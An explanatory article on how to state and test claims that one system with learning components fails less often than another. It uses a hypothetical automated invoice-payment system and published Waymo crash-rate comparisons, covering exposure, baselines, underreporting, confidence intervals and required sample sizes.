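# Evidence standards for comparing failure rates of systems with learning components

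## What a claim of fewer failures has to state

Reliability engineering measures and predicts how often systems fail. Much of its work is comparison, such as testing whether a new design fails less often than the old one or than the people who previously did the job. Its methods developed around hardware, and later around software that stayed the same until somebody changed it. Many systems now contain learning components, such as the vision system of a driverless car or a language model that handles invoices. The behaviour of these components comes from data and can change through retraining, stored memory or feedback, so it takes more care to establish what is being compared.

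A hypothetical company pays its suppliers' invoices automatically. Its design A is one frozen model that reads each invoice and releases the payment. Over 10,000 payments, A released 20 wrong ones. Design B adds a second model that checks the first, and a memory that the system updates after each case. B released 8 wrong payments in 10,000. The company could mean several different things by saying that B fails less often, and these counts support some of those claims much better than others.

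### Counts, exposure and rates

A failure is an outcome that counts as the system not doing its job under a written rule, which has to be written before anyone sees the data. A demand is one occasion on which the system has to act (here, one payment). Exposure is the amount of use in which failures could have occurred, measured in demands, miles or hours. The failure rate is failures divided by exposure, which is 0.2% for A and 0.08% for B.

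Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, distinguish failures from the faults that cause them. A run of a program fails when its outputs do not meet the requirements, and the fault is whatever in the instructions has to change to prevent that failure from happening again. The distinction matters because teams like to report how many bugs they fixed, which doesn't show how much the failure rate fell. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reprints figures that E. N. Adams collected on nine IBM products, in which about a third of the faults were so obscure that each would cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calculates that removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure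 every five years lowers it by 0.2.

A claim of fewer failures has to state the exposure, such as miles driven, because raw counts can reverse a ranking. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, examined the records of four companies that tested driverless cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The records list disengagements, which are exits from autonomous mode, not crashes. Waymo had the most, 224, compared with 58 for Zoox. But Waymo had the lowest rate of the four per thousand miles (0.083) and Zoox the highest (0.593), because Waymo's cars had driven about 2.7 million miles and Zoox's fewer than 100,000.

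A claim of fewer failures has to define the unit of exposure as carefully as the count. B's checker might send a payment back for a second attempt. If the unit is an attempt, the same invoice enters B's denominator twice and A's once.

The claim also has to state the operational profile, which is the mix of situations a system meets in use and how often each occurs. To get the probability of failure, Zhao adds up the probabilities of all the demands on which the system fails. Two users of the same program can therefore see quite different failure rates. Zhao gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who drew 90% of their questions from the easier set would get about 87% right answers, and a user with the opposite mix would get about 59%.

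The payment example can go wrong in this way. Suppose A and B are equally good, and each fails on 5 in 10,000 payments to known suppliers and 50 in 10,000 payments to new ones. If a third of A's payments went to new suppliers but only one in fifteen of B's did, the expected failures per 10,000 payments are 20 for A and 8 for B.

For AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses and takes actions), the profile is hard even to write down. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that its designers did not list. They take this as a reason to work towards formal operating conditions.

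### What the two counts support on their own

If every payment has the same small probability *p* of going wrong, and no payment's outcome affects another's, the number of failures in *n* payments follows a binomial distribution with average *np*. Where exposure is measured in hours or miles, the usual model is the Poisson distribution. It assumes that failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, so the expected number over an exposure *t* is λ*t*, and the probability of exactly *k* failures is e^(−λt)(λt)^k / k!. When failures are rare, the two models give nearly the same results. Under the Poisson model, the standard deviation of a count is the square root of its average, so a system that averages 20 wrong payments per 10,000 will quite often have 15 or 25 by chance.

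A 95% confidence interval turns a count into a range of plausible rates. If the study were repeated many times, at least 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. For A's 20 failures, the interval runs from about 12 to 31 per 10,000, and for B's 8, from about 3.5 to 16. The intervals overlap slightly, which is not enough to tell whether the true rates differ. That requires a test that compares the two counts directly.

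All of this assumes independent failures and a constant rate, and there is reason to doubt both for B. Suppose B's memory stores a wrong account number for one supplier and B then pays five invoices into that account. Five of the eight failures then come from one mistake. Zhao points out that 2,000 linked observations can hold far less information than 2,000 independent ones, so the usual interval comes out too narrow. The problem also appears in the California data, where Pan and colleagues found that the variance of Waymo's monthly disengagements was about twice what a Poisson model allows, and Pony AI's about three times.

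Musa and Ackerman reserve the constant-rate model for software that does not change and whose operational profile does not change, such as the permanently installed software of a computer terminal. But B's memory changes after every payment. This is the less serious of the two problems. If B's failures are independent but its rate drifts, 8 in 10,000 is still a fair estimate of its *average* rate over those payments, though its current rate may be different.

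### What the claim has to fix

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, describe a habit of starting from whatever data exist. They want the evaluator to first write down the decision or capability in question, then ask what evidence would bear on it. Pan and colleagues hold that reliability is meaningful only when a claim has three parts: a definition of failure, an operational envelope (the users, inputs, tools and conditions for which the claim holds), and evidence from both testing and use.

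Failure is hard to define even for payments. The rule has to cover whether a correct payment that goes out a day late is a failure, and whether a payment that B's checker refuses to release and passes to a clerk is one. If the checker held back 500 invoices, B's lower failure count is partly due to the clerk. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands over to a person. Zhao instead requires each claim to state whether escalation is acceptable. Zhao's position seems safer for comparisons, since a system that escalated every invoice would never release a wrong payment.

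The rule also needs severity classes. If three of B's eight errors sent money to a fraudster, and all twenty of A's were duplicate payments that the suppliers returned, the lower count does not show that B is safer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes a standard record for AI agents at financial firms. It would withhold the record from any agent that misses a safety minimum, however good the agent's average.

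A person or a system also has to apply the rule. Zhao distinguishes a failure from the judgement that a failure occurred, because the judge can be wrong. If B's own checking model also labels the failures, then whenever it overlooks an error, the payment goes out and the failure isn't counted.

Next comes the exact release, one fixed configuration of the whole system: models, prompts, tools, memory rules and code. Hsu and colleagues list what identifies a deployed agent, at a minimum:

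- the model and its version
- the surrounding software and its policy settings
- the tools the agent can call
- its credentials and role
- the environment, including where the model runs
- the accountable owner
- the time at which all this was in force

When several agents work together, the minimum list also includes how they are connected and what each may delegate to which others. For B, a claim must also state the contents of the memory at a stated time, which the list does not include.

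Last, the claim has to state what size of difference it means. "Fewer" may mean any reduction at all, which is a claim of superiority. Or the company may want B for another reason, such as cost, and only need to know that B is not much worse. That is a claim of non-inferiority, and it has to state a margin. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) bases both conclusions on where the 95% confidence interval for the difference lies. For failure rates, where lower is better, superiority requires the whole interval for B's rate minus A's to lie below zero. Non-inferiority requires it to lie below the margin, say 5 wrong payments per 10,000. In both cases, the probability of wrongly reaching the conclusion is 2.5%.

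The agency also warns that a careless trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are, which helps a false claim of non-inferiority but not one of superiority. Similarly, a company that overlooks half its wrong payments at random will find it easier to conclude that B is no worse than A, even if it is worse.

Zhao writes out a specimen claim for a customer-support model, with a population, a unit of use, a severity level, a numerical bound and limits on change. One for the payment system might read:

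> Release B.2, with its memory frozen as of 31 March, makes fewer wrong payments of severity 2 or higher per 10,000 than release A.1 on the mix of invoices the company received from January to March. Staff judge each payment within 30 days, without knowing which release handled it. The claim lapses if any model, prompt, tool or memory entry changes, or if more than a fifth of the invoices come from new suppliers.

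### Releases, streams of releases, and designs

The specimen compares two frozen releases. A's 20 failures suit that comparison because A stayed the same from the first payment to the last. B's release did not change either, since its rule for writing to memory stayed the same, but the contents of the memory did. B's 8 failures therefore came from a long series of slightly different systems and are poorly suited to the comparison. If seven of them occurred in the first 2,000 payments, B's current failure rate may be much lower than 8 in 10,000. If seven occurred in the last 2,000, the memory may be filling up with bad entries. To measure a frozen B, the company has to stop B from writing to its memory and run it on fresh payments.

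A buyer often wants to know whether two years of B's releases, each a correction or retraining of the last, will bring fewer failures than two years of A's. Littlewood distinguishes estimates based on the version that will go into service from predictions based on reliability growth, the fall in the failure rate as people find and correct faults. Growth predictions use the whole series of corrected versions and extend its trend into the future. Anyone relying on them has to trust that the trend will continue, though a new debugging team or a new function could break it, and that the latest fix did not make matters worse. B's 8 failures come from a single period at the start of its series of releases, so they give no evidence of how well B's engineers repair the faults they find, and A's 20 failures give none about A's engineers.

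The boldest claim is that a design with a checker and a memory fails less often than a single frozen model, whoever installs it. B's memory came from one learning history, the particular sequence of experience that brought a learning system to its present state. If a forged invoice had arrived in the first week instead of the tenth, B might have learned to distrust a whole class of suppliers, or to trust the forger. Another customer's invoices would have produced a different memory. For a claim about all the histories B could have had, the 10,000 payments therefore count as one observation of B, and one observation can't show how much results vary between histories. The same limit applies to A, because its frozen model came from one training run.

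### How the parts change

Retraining between releases is the easiest change to deal with because it happens on a known date. For safety-critical software, Littlewood recommends treating a program after a fix as a new program and counting only its experience since the fix. Under that rule, A's exposure goes back to zero whenever the company retrains it.

Memory written during use has no such date. Pan and colleagues would treat every update that a self-changing system retains as a repair, with its own version number, independent testing, and a comparison of failures before and after. Taken literally, this rule would give B 10,000 versions with one payment each, and nobody could test those. The company could instead let B write to its memory once a week from a batch of reviewed cases. That would leave few enough versions to test, but it would slow the learning that the memory was meant to provide.

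A supplier can also change its model without telling anyone. If A calls a model that an outside firm hosts, the company cannot be sure that A is frozen, because its own records would show no new release when the model changed. Zhao cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. Rerunning a fixed set of old invoices every night would catch some of these changes, but not one that affects only invoices unlike those in the set.

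The system can also stay the same while its users or surroundings change. For example, the company may expand into a new country, or fraudsters may work out what gets past the checker. Zhao adds a less obvious case, a change in the judging. If auditors start verifying account numbers in April, the recorded failure rate rises although neither the system nor its use has changed. A log has to record changes in configuration, use and judging separately because each weakens a different part of the claim.

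Pan and colleagues write, "Evidence expires when the model, corpus, or tool chain changes." They argue that this happens because the parts interact. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no single part appears to have failed. Measured results therefore support a claim only for the configuration that produced them, and after a change somebody has to document it and retest whatever it affects. Hsu and colleagues distinguish changes that void a claim from those that call for partial retesting and those that make no difference. Even that sorting is difficult for B. Replacing the first model leaves the checker's code untouched, but the new model will make different mistakes, and the checker's record is based entirely on catching the old model's mistakes.

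## Choosing a baseline and making the counts comparable

Once the company has chosen which release of B to measure, it has to choose a baseline. This might be A, the clerks who paid the invoices before A, or a better version of A that its supplier has since released. B could have a lower failure rate than one of these and a higher rate than another.

Driverless cars are the best-documented case. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, publishes its crashes and its mileage, and outside researchers have reworked the figures. A comparison of this kind goes in roughly this order:

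1. Name the decision that the comparison should inform.
2. Choose the baseline that bears on that decision.
3. Count the same kind of failure on both sides, in the same units.
4. Match the conditions under which the two sides operated.
5. Correct for failures that nobody reported.
6. Repeat the calculation with other defensible choices and see how far the result moves.

For crash studies, *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) gives fifteen recommendations that cover most of these steps. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, the study of what has already happened on the road. Four of the fifteen authors work at Waymo. The others come from universities, insurers, the driverless-car company Cruise, a developer of driverless trucks and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund.

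Five recommendations concern validity. Researchers should make the crash and mileage data compatible, err against the automated system where a bias remains, prefer directly measurable outcomes, transform the data where the raw outcomes are not informative enough, and quantify the uncertainty. Five more concern transparency. Researchers should cite every data source, describe both sets of data, describe the deployment, document each step of the analysis, and state the limitations. The last five concern interpretation. Researchers should justify the scope, ask a specific question, draw only conclusions that the study's design supports, be cautious in reasoning from minor crashes to severe ones, and give rates in crashes per mile.

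Differences in miles per crash can mislead. Suppose one automated system drives 1 million miles per crash against a baseline of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a baseline of 250,000. Both gain 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its baseline and the second has 50% fewer.

The advice to use assumptions that count against the automated system suits a regulator deciding whether to allow it. But if a rival company used Waymo as its baseline, those assumptions would understate Waymo's safety and make the rival look safer by comparison. A more general rule would be to use assumptions that count against whichever side the claim favours.

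### Which drivers to compare with

Waymo's reported totals, which combine all software releases, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, which is 82% fewer. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% fewer. Over the full distance, Waymo's cars had roughly 180 injury crashes and 3 serious ones, compared with about 1,020 and 58 expected at the human rate.

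The human baseline in this comparison is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on the same kinds of street in the same areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo calls this the status quo. It's the right baseline for a city that wants to know how its injury count would change if driverless miles replaced average human-driven miles.

But a robotaxi trip may well replace a trip with a professional driver. Waymo answers that no public data give both crashes and mileage for taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes. However, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites work by Chen and Shladover that did compare Uber drivers with driverless Waymo and Cruise cars in San Francisco.

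Another complaint is that the average driver is too easy to beat, which Streetsblog USA made in its headline *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). Waymo's own researchers partly agree. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues argue that an automated car should do at least as well as a sober driver, since society expects people to drive sober, but they still use the average driver as their main baseline.

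The crash rate of sober, attentive drivers is a stricter baseline than that of all drivers, but it is harder to calculate. Police record crashes that involve alcohol, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober. Scanlon and colleagues report that Goodall instead scaled down the overall crash rate, using estimates from naturalistic driving studies of how much less often "sober, rested, attentive, and cautious" drivers crash. Waymo also compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the hazard. That comparison needs no mileage data, but its result is only as reliable as the model. To match Waymo's published injury rate, attentive drivers would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average driver's.

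Newer cars are a third possible baseline, because they have better safety equipment. Researchers at the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Jang reports that other people made nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, which was 88% and 92% fewer than for the overall driving population. The reductions were only slightly smaller against recent models, at 86% and 90%.

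Liability claims also better reflect who caused a crash, which the police-record comparison leaves out by design. But two injury claims are too few for a precise estimate. If average drivers would have had about 25, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 70% to 99% because of chance alone.

### Counting the same events in the same units

Since 2021, the American road-safety regulator has required operators of automated cars to report any crash that causes property damage, injury or death. Police records have a much higher threshold. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the speed of each vehicle changed by less than 1 mile per hour, and few people would report such a collision to the police. Waymo therefore concentrates on outcomes that both sets of records contain: a reported injury, an airbag deployment, or a serious injury or death. For serious injuries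 and deaths, it obtains the police report and uses the officer's severity rating, both for its own crashes and for those in the baseline.

The same outcome can mean different things in automated-vehicle and human crash records. RAVE warns that towing is one such outcome, since a person can drive home with a dented bumper, while a driverless car with a damaged sensor may be unable to move. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, and 159 in which only the other party's vehicle did. When Jang treated any tow as a sign of severity, sideswipes between vehicles going the same way made up 2.2 times as large a share of automated-vehicle crashes as of human ones. Counting only tows of the other vehicle reversed the finding, lowering the ratio to 0.34.

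The rates being compared must also use the same unit. In 2022, Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles and had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That makes 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed *vehicles* per million miles. Waymo's rate counts Waymo vehicles in crashes, so the human rate has to count vehicles too. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There was one crash in 200 miles, but each driver had one crash in 100 miles, so a driverless car that crashes once in 100 miles is no worse than either of them.

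Scanlon and colleagues found this mistake in several published studies that took their human baselines from summary statistics. It makes the automated fleet look worse than it is. At the national average of 1.8 vehicles per crash, it would lower Waymo's human benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.1, and Waymo's reduction relative to that benchmark from 82% to 68%.

### Matching the conditions

Waymo takes its human benchmark from police records in the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways. Within a county, dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo weights the human crash rate of each small area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there.

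The same calculation works on the earlier payment example, in which A and B were equally good but B handled fewer new suppliers. The company gets B's benchmark by applying A's failure rates (5 in 10,000 for known suppliers and 50 in 10,000 for new ones) to B's mix, in which one payment in fifteen went to a new supplier. This gives 14/15 × 5 + 1/15 × 50 = 8 failures per 10,000, which is the same as B's own rate, so B's apparent advantage disappears.

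Scanlon and colleagues describe an analysis of Waymo's driving in San Francisco, where early testing took place in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars went where customers were, and the human crash rate for that mix of areas was over 30% higher than the county's. Using the unadjusted county rate as the benchmark would have overstated the cars' safety relative to human drivers during early testing and understated it after the launch.

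Reweighting can adjust only for conditions measured for both the system and the baseline. Human mileage by area is available only as an annual average, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night. If a taxi service does a larger share of its driving at night than the public does, which seems likely, the benchmark is somewhat too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it appears.

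Driver-assistance features allow a closer match when some cars of a model have the feature and others don't. RAVE cites a study by Cicchino, who compared such cars and found that those with both a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often. Systems that the driver turns on and off are harder to judge. If people mostly use such a system on easy roads, a baseline that covers all roads will make it look safer than it is. The failure rule also has to state whether a crash counts against the driver or the system when the driver takes over a second before the impact.

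### Failures that nobody reported

The American regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Waymo's sensors detect its crashes, and it must report them by law, so it divides the human injury rate by 0.68 to account for unreported crashes. Without this correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is about 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower.

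The correction can matter more in individual cities. In Los Angeles, removing it cuts the reduction from 65% to 49%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may vary by location and that it has no straightforward way to calculate a confidence interval for the estimate.

Waymo does not correct for unreported crashes when it compares airbag deployments or serious injuries, although people probably fail to report some of those crashes too. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment. This is better evidence than the 82% figure for injuries because it doesn't depend on an estimate of how many crashes went unreported.

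Researchers can also leave the human count alone and remove minor crashes from the automated count. *Rise of the machines* (2026), a study led by Eric Teoh at IIHS, did this by using the written account of each crash to classify it as reportable to the police or not. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the institute's summary, reports that this left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places and years. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

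Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Collision Repair Mag reports that the Austin figure covers only about 555,000 miles. At the study's overall human crash rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, too few for the Austin result to mean much.

The San Francisco figure is harder to dismiss. Streetsblog USA suggests that it may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes are reportable to the police. If San Francisco's police record fewer minor crashes than other forces do, the human count there is too low, while the researchers would still have counted all of Waymo's. Waymo's own comparison for the city, which uses injuries and corrects for missing reports, gives a 90% reduction.

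### How far the result moves

Another possible bias is that Waymo's cars often have nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty.

Jang estimated the effect from 167 driverless crashes. Someone was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% for human drivers. The share was 44% when the automated car had passengers and 14% when it was empty, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Jang adds that trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

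Those shares allow a rough stress test. If every Waymo car had carried someone and the number of crashes had stayed the same, Waymo's injury rate might have been 44/28 times as high, or about 1.04 per million miles.

| Choice | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers, injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Waymo publishes it | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| No correction for unreported human crashes | 0.67 | 2.56 | 74% |
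| Every Waymo car occupied (rough estimate) | 1.04 | 3.77 | 72% |
| Both changes | 1.04 | 2.56 | 59% |

Whether to adjust for occupancy depends on the decision. A city that wants fewer people in hospital should not adjust, because removing the driver removes someone who could get hurt. Someone who wants to know whether the software drives better than a person should. There is a reduction either way, but its size is much less certain than a figure of 82% suggests.

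When Waymo's crash rate is compared with that of human drivers, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller group. Once the human data covers 100 million miles, adding trillions more barely narrows the interval. Waymo is therefore right to reject the objection that a few hundred million miles is too small a sample to compare with the billions that humans drive. The width of the interval depends far more on the number of Waymo's crashes. Waymo had three serious crashes where 58 were expected, which puts the reduction between about 85% and 99%, and it has too few miles to report deaths separately.

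Independence is a more serious concern. Waymo's researchers developed the benchmarks, though they published them in peer-reviewed journals and in some cases before the results. Lin and colleagues describe the general problem that the operator has both the most complete data and an interest in the outcome. Waymo lets anyone download its crash list and its mileage by area, and points out that the regulator can investigate discrepancies in its reports. The IIHS analysis is independent, but it relies on mileage that Waymo published and crash reports that operators wrote.

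Hughes (2026) complains in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The IIHS researchers themselves consider their method of coding crash narratives unsustainable as the number of crashes grows. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for the coding. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model coded only 7 of them that way. Jang attributes this to the model drifting towards the operator's account, and therefore used the contact points to decide which vehicle struck the other.

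Jang's main comparison avoids the mileage problem by covering only the mix of crash types. Using crashes from 2021 to 2024, Jang compared driverless vehicles with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. The turning result is weaker because the regulator's data can't be used to check how accurately the model identified those crashes.

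A mix of crash types can't show which fleet crashes less, since doubling every type of crash would leave the mix unchanged, but it can serve as a check on the rates. In the more severe rear-end crashes, Jang found that automated vehicles struck another vehicle about 0.12 times as often as another vehicle struck them, compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers. *Rise of the machines* found that Waymo vehicles rear-ended others at a rate 91% below the human rate and were rear-ended at a rate 40% below it. Those rates are 9% and 60% of the human rates, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.15, which is close to Jang's figure. The agreement is reassuring about the methods, although both studies start from the same federal crash reports.

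### Baselines for AI agents

For an AI agent, the easiest baseline is usually the previous release. The same logs record the failures of both releases, so missing reports distort the comparison less than they do when self-driving cars are compared with human drivers. This baseline is suitable for deciding whether to install an update, but the comparison does not show that either release is good enough or that the design has any advantage over a simpler one.

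Testing B's design requires comparing it with a simpler system that has the same computing budget. B runs two models on each invoice and consults a memory, so suppose it costs three times as much per payment as A. For the same money, the company could run A three times and accept the majority answer. If A then made 11 wrong payments in 10,000 instead of 20, extra computing would account for nine of the twelve failures that B seemed to prevent. The remaining difference, 8 failures against 11, could easily be due to chance.

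The budget should also include people's time. If B's checker passes 500 invoices to a clerk, the repeated A should be allowed to pass on 500 too, perhaps those on which its three answers disagree. A company that now runs A once per invoice will still want to compare B with a single run of A, because that comparison shows what the purchase would change. But a large improvement over a single run is not evidence that checkers and memories are a good use of the money.

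The human process is the baseline here, like the average human driver in Waymo's comparison, and its errors can also go unreported. A clerk's mistake may be discovered only when a supplier complains, and a supplier who is paid twice may not mention it. B's software may log far more of its own errors. Lin and colleagues warn that differences in what systems record can make their performance appear to differ.

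The company can estimate how many errors are missing from its records by having auditors recheck a random sample of payments from each side. If they find 25 wrong payments by clerks and the existing records contain only 17 of them, or 68%, the company should divide the clerks' recorded failure rate by 0.68. With only 25 errors, the true share could be anywhere from about 46% to 85%, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.2 times the recorded rate. The sample has to be large enough for the auditors to find a useful number of errors.

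The company must also measure the baseline over the same period as the new system. American road deaths fell from 3.35 per 100 million miles in 1976 to 1.20 in 2024, according to Scanlon and colleagues. A safety device introduced in 2024 that had no effect would therefore look 64% effective if compared with the 1976 rate. Some police databases appear years after the crashes they record, but the average decline was only about 2% a year, so a benchmark that is a year or two old adds little error in that case.

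Software can improve much faster. Suppose A made its 20 errors between January and March, B made its 8 between April and June, and A's supplier released a better model in April that would have made only 10. Comparing the two periods would attribute to B an improvement the company could have had by updating A. If the company would have installed the better model anyway, the baseline should be the updated A. A fall in attempted fraud in April would also exaggerate B's advantage, even if A had not changed.

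The simplest remedy is to assign each incoming invoice to A or B at random during the same weeks. Alternatively, both systems can process every invoice while only one releases payments. This gives two answers for each invoice and removes any difference in the mix of invoices. It suits frozen systems better than B, because B would learn from the consequences of A's payments, and fraudsters would adapt to whichever system was paying them. Random assignment avoids this but gives B only half the invoices to learn from, so B may learn more slowly during the test than it would in eventual use.

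## How much data rare failures require

Random assignment makes the comparison between A and B fair, but the company still has to decide how many invoices to run. The number depends mainly on how often the two designs fail, because a test that produces almost no failures gives little evidence about which design fails more often.

### A run without failures

Suppose B handles *n* payments without an error, and each payment has the same independent probability *p* of going wrong. The probability of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when *p* is small. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability equals 5%. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

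To claim that no more than 1 payment in 10,000 is wrong, the company needs about 30,000 payments without an error. After 10,000 error-free payments, it can claim only that the error rate is below 3 in 10,000.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, the failure rate at which the test would have a 5% chance of producing at most one failure. One wrong payment in 30,000 gives a bound of 1.6 in 10,000. A test that allows for one failure needs about 47,000 payments to support the original claim. The bound is about 6.3/n with two failures and 7.8/n with three.

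Systems that meet the claimed failure rate often do not pass a test that allows no failures. If B's true rate were 1 in 20,000, half the claimed maximum, it would have a 22% chance of processing 30,000 payments without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance would be 74%. A company that wants a realistic chance of passing should plan a longer test that allows a few failures.

B also has to stay the same throughout the run, with its memory frozen and its model unchanged. At 10,000 payments a quarter, a run of 30,000 takes nine months. If the supplier replaces the model every six months, no release of B will handle enough live payments to support the claim.

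### Comparing two counts

The observed counts, 20 failures for A and 8 for B in 10,000 payments each, need a different calculation. If the two designs had the same failure rate, each of the 28 failures would be as likely to come from B as from A. The number from B would then follow a binomial distribution with 28 trials and probability one half. This holds whatever the shared failure rate is, so the test doesn't require an estimate of it.

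The probability of 8 or fewer heads in 28 tosses is 0.018. Doubling it, to allow for an equally lopsided result in A's favour, gives 0.036, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. So the company has fair evidence that B's rate was lower, but poor evidence of how much lower. B's rate was 0.4 times A's, and the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.15 to 0.95, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

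The result is also fragile, since a ninth wrong payment by B would have raised the two-sided probability from 0.036 to 0.061. The test assumes that failures are independent, so the evidence would be weaker than it looks if the counts were overdispersed (varied more than independent failures would produce).

If two systems have the same failure rate but different exposure, each system's expected share of the failures equals its share of the total exposure. For example, if B had handled twice as many payments as A, it would be expected to have two-thirds of the failures. Waymo uses a binomial method of this kind to calculate the confidence intervals for its percentage reductions.

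### Planning the size of a test

Before a test begins, the company can work out how many payments it needs to reach a given power, which is the probability of detecting a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. A common target is 80%.

Call the two failure rates r1 and r2. With *n* demands for each design, the difference between the observed rates has a standard deviation of √((r1 + r2)/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard deviations. To exceed that 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting r1 − r2 equal to 2.80 standard deviations and solving for *n* gives the number of demands for each design:

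n ≈ 7.85 (r1 + r2) / (r1 − r2)²

Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 0.2% to 0.1% takes about 23,500 payments per design, while detecting a fall to 0.18% takes about 746,000. The table applies the formula to three failure rates.

| Reduction in failures | Failures expected from the old design | Demands per design if the old rate is 2% | If it is 0.2% | If it is 0.002% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
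| 90% | 11 | 530 | 5,300 | 530,000 |
| 50% | 47 | 2,400 | 23,500 | 2.4 million |
| 20% | 353 | 17,700 | 177,000 | 17.7 million |
| 10% | 1,490 | 74,600 | 746,000 | 74.6 million |

The number of failures needed depends only on the proportional reduction. Showing that a new design halves the failure rate requires about 47 failures of the old one. That takes 2,400 demands if the old design fails on 2% of them, and 2.4 million if it fails on one in 50,000.

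Small reductions take more data to detect because the difference between the rates is squared in the formula. The difference is five times smaller for a 10% reduction than for a 50% one, and the test has to be about 32 times larger. The top row is only a rough guide, since the new design would fail about once and the normal approximation behind the formula is poor for such small counts.

The observed failure rates were 0.2% for A and 0.08% for B. For these rates, the formula gives about 15,300 payments per design. If they were the true rates, a test with 10,000 payments per design had only just over a 60% chance of detecting the difference.

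A claim of non-inferiority can require less data, because the company adds its margin to the difference in the denominator. With the earlier margin of 5 wrong payments per 10,000 and the same true rates, the company would need about 7,600 payments per design. But if A and B both have a true rate of 0.2%, it would need about 126,000 per design.

### Deaths per mile

Road deaths are so rare that these calculations give very long distances. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they match or beat the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They converted the distances into years by assuming a fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour, which would cover about 22 million miles a year.

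| What the test has to show | Miles | Years for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human rate, if nobody dies during the test | 275 million | 12.5 |
| The fleet's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 400 |
| A rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (50% power) | 5 billion | 225 |
| The same, with 80% power | 11 billion | 518 |
| A rate below the human one, if it is truly 5% lower (80% power) | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 |

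The arithmetic is right. The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of three, which here divides 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The figure of 8.8 billion miles is the distance at which that rate would produce 96 deaths, the number needed to estimate a rate to within 20%. Writers often quote the 5 billion miles without mentioning that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would still have a 50% chance of failing the test after driving that far.

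The last three figures use a one-sided test at the 5% level. A two-sided test would raise the 11 billion to about 14 billion. The figures also assume that the human rate is known exactly, which is why Kalra and Paddock call their results optimistic. One year's deaths only estimate the underlying rate, but that uncertainty matters little when the human data cover 3 trillion miles a year. The rate had also fallen from 1.73 in 1994, and such changes could matter a great deal over a test that lasts centuries.

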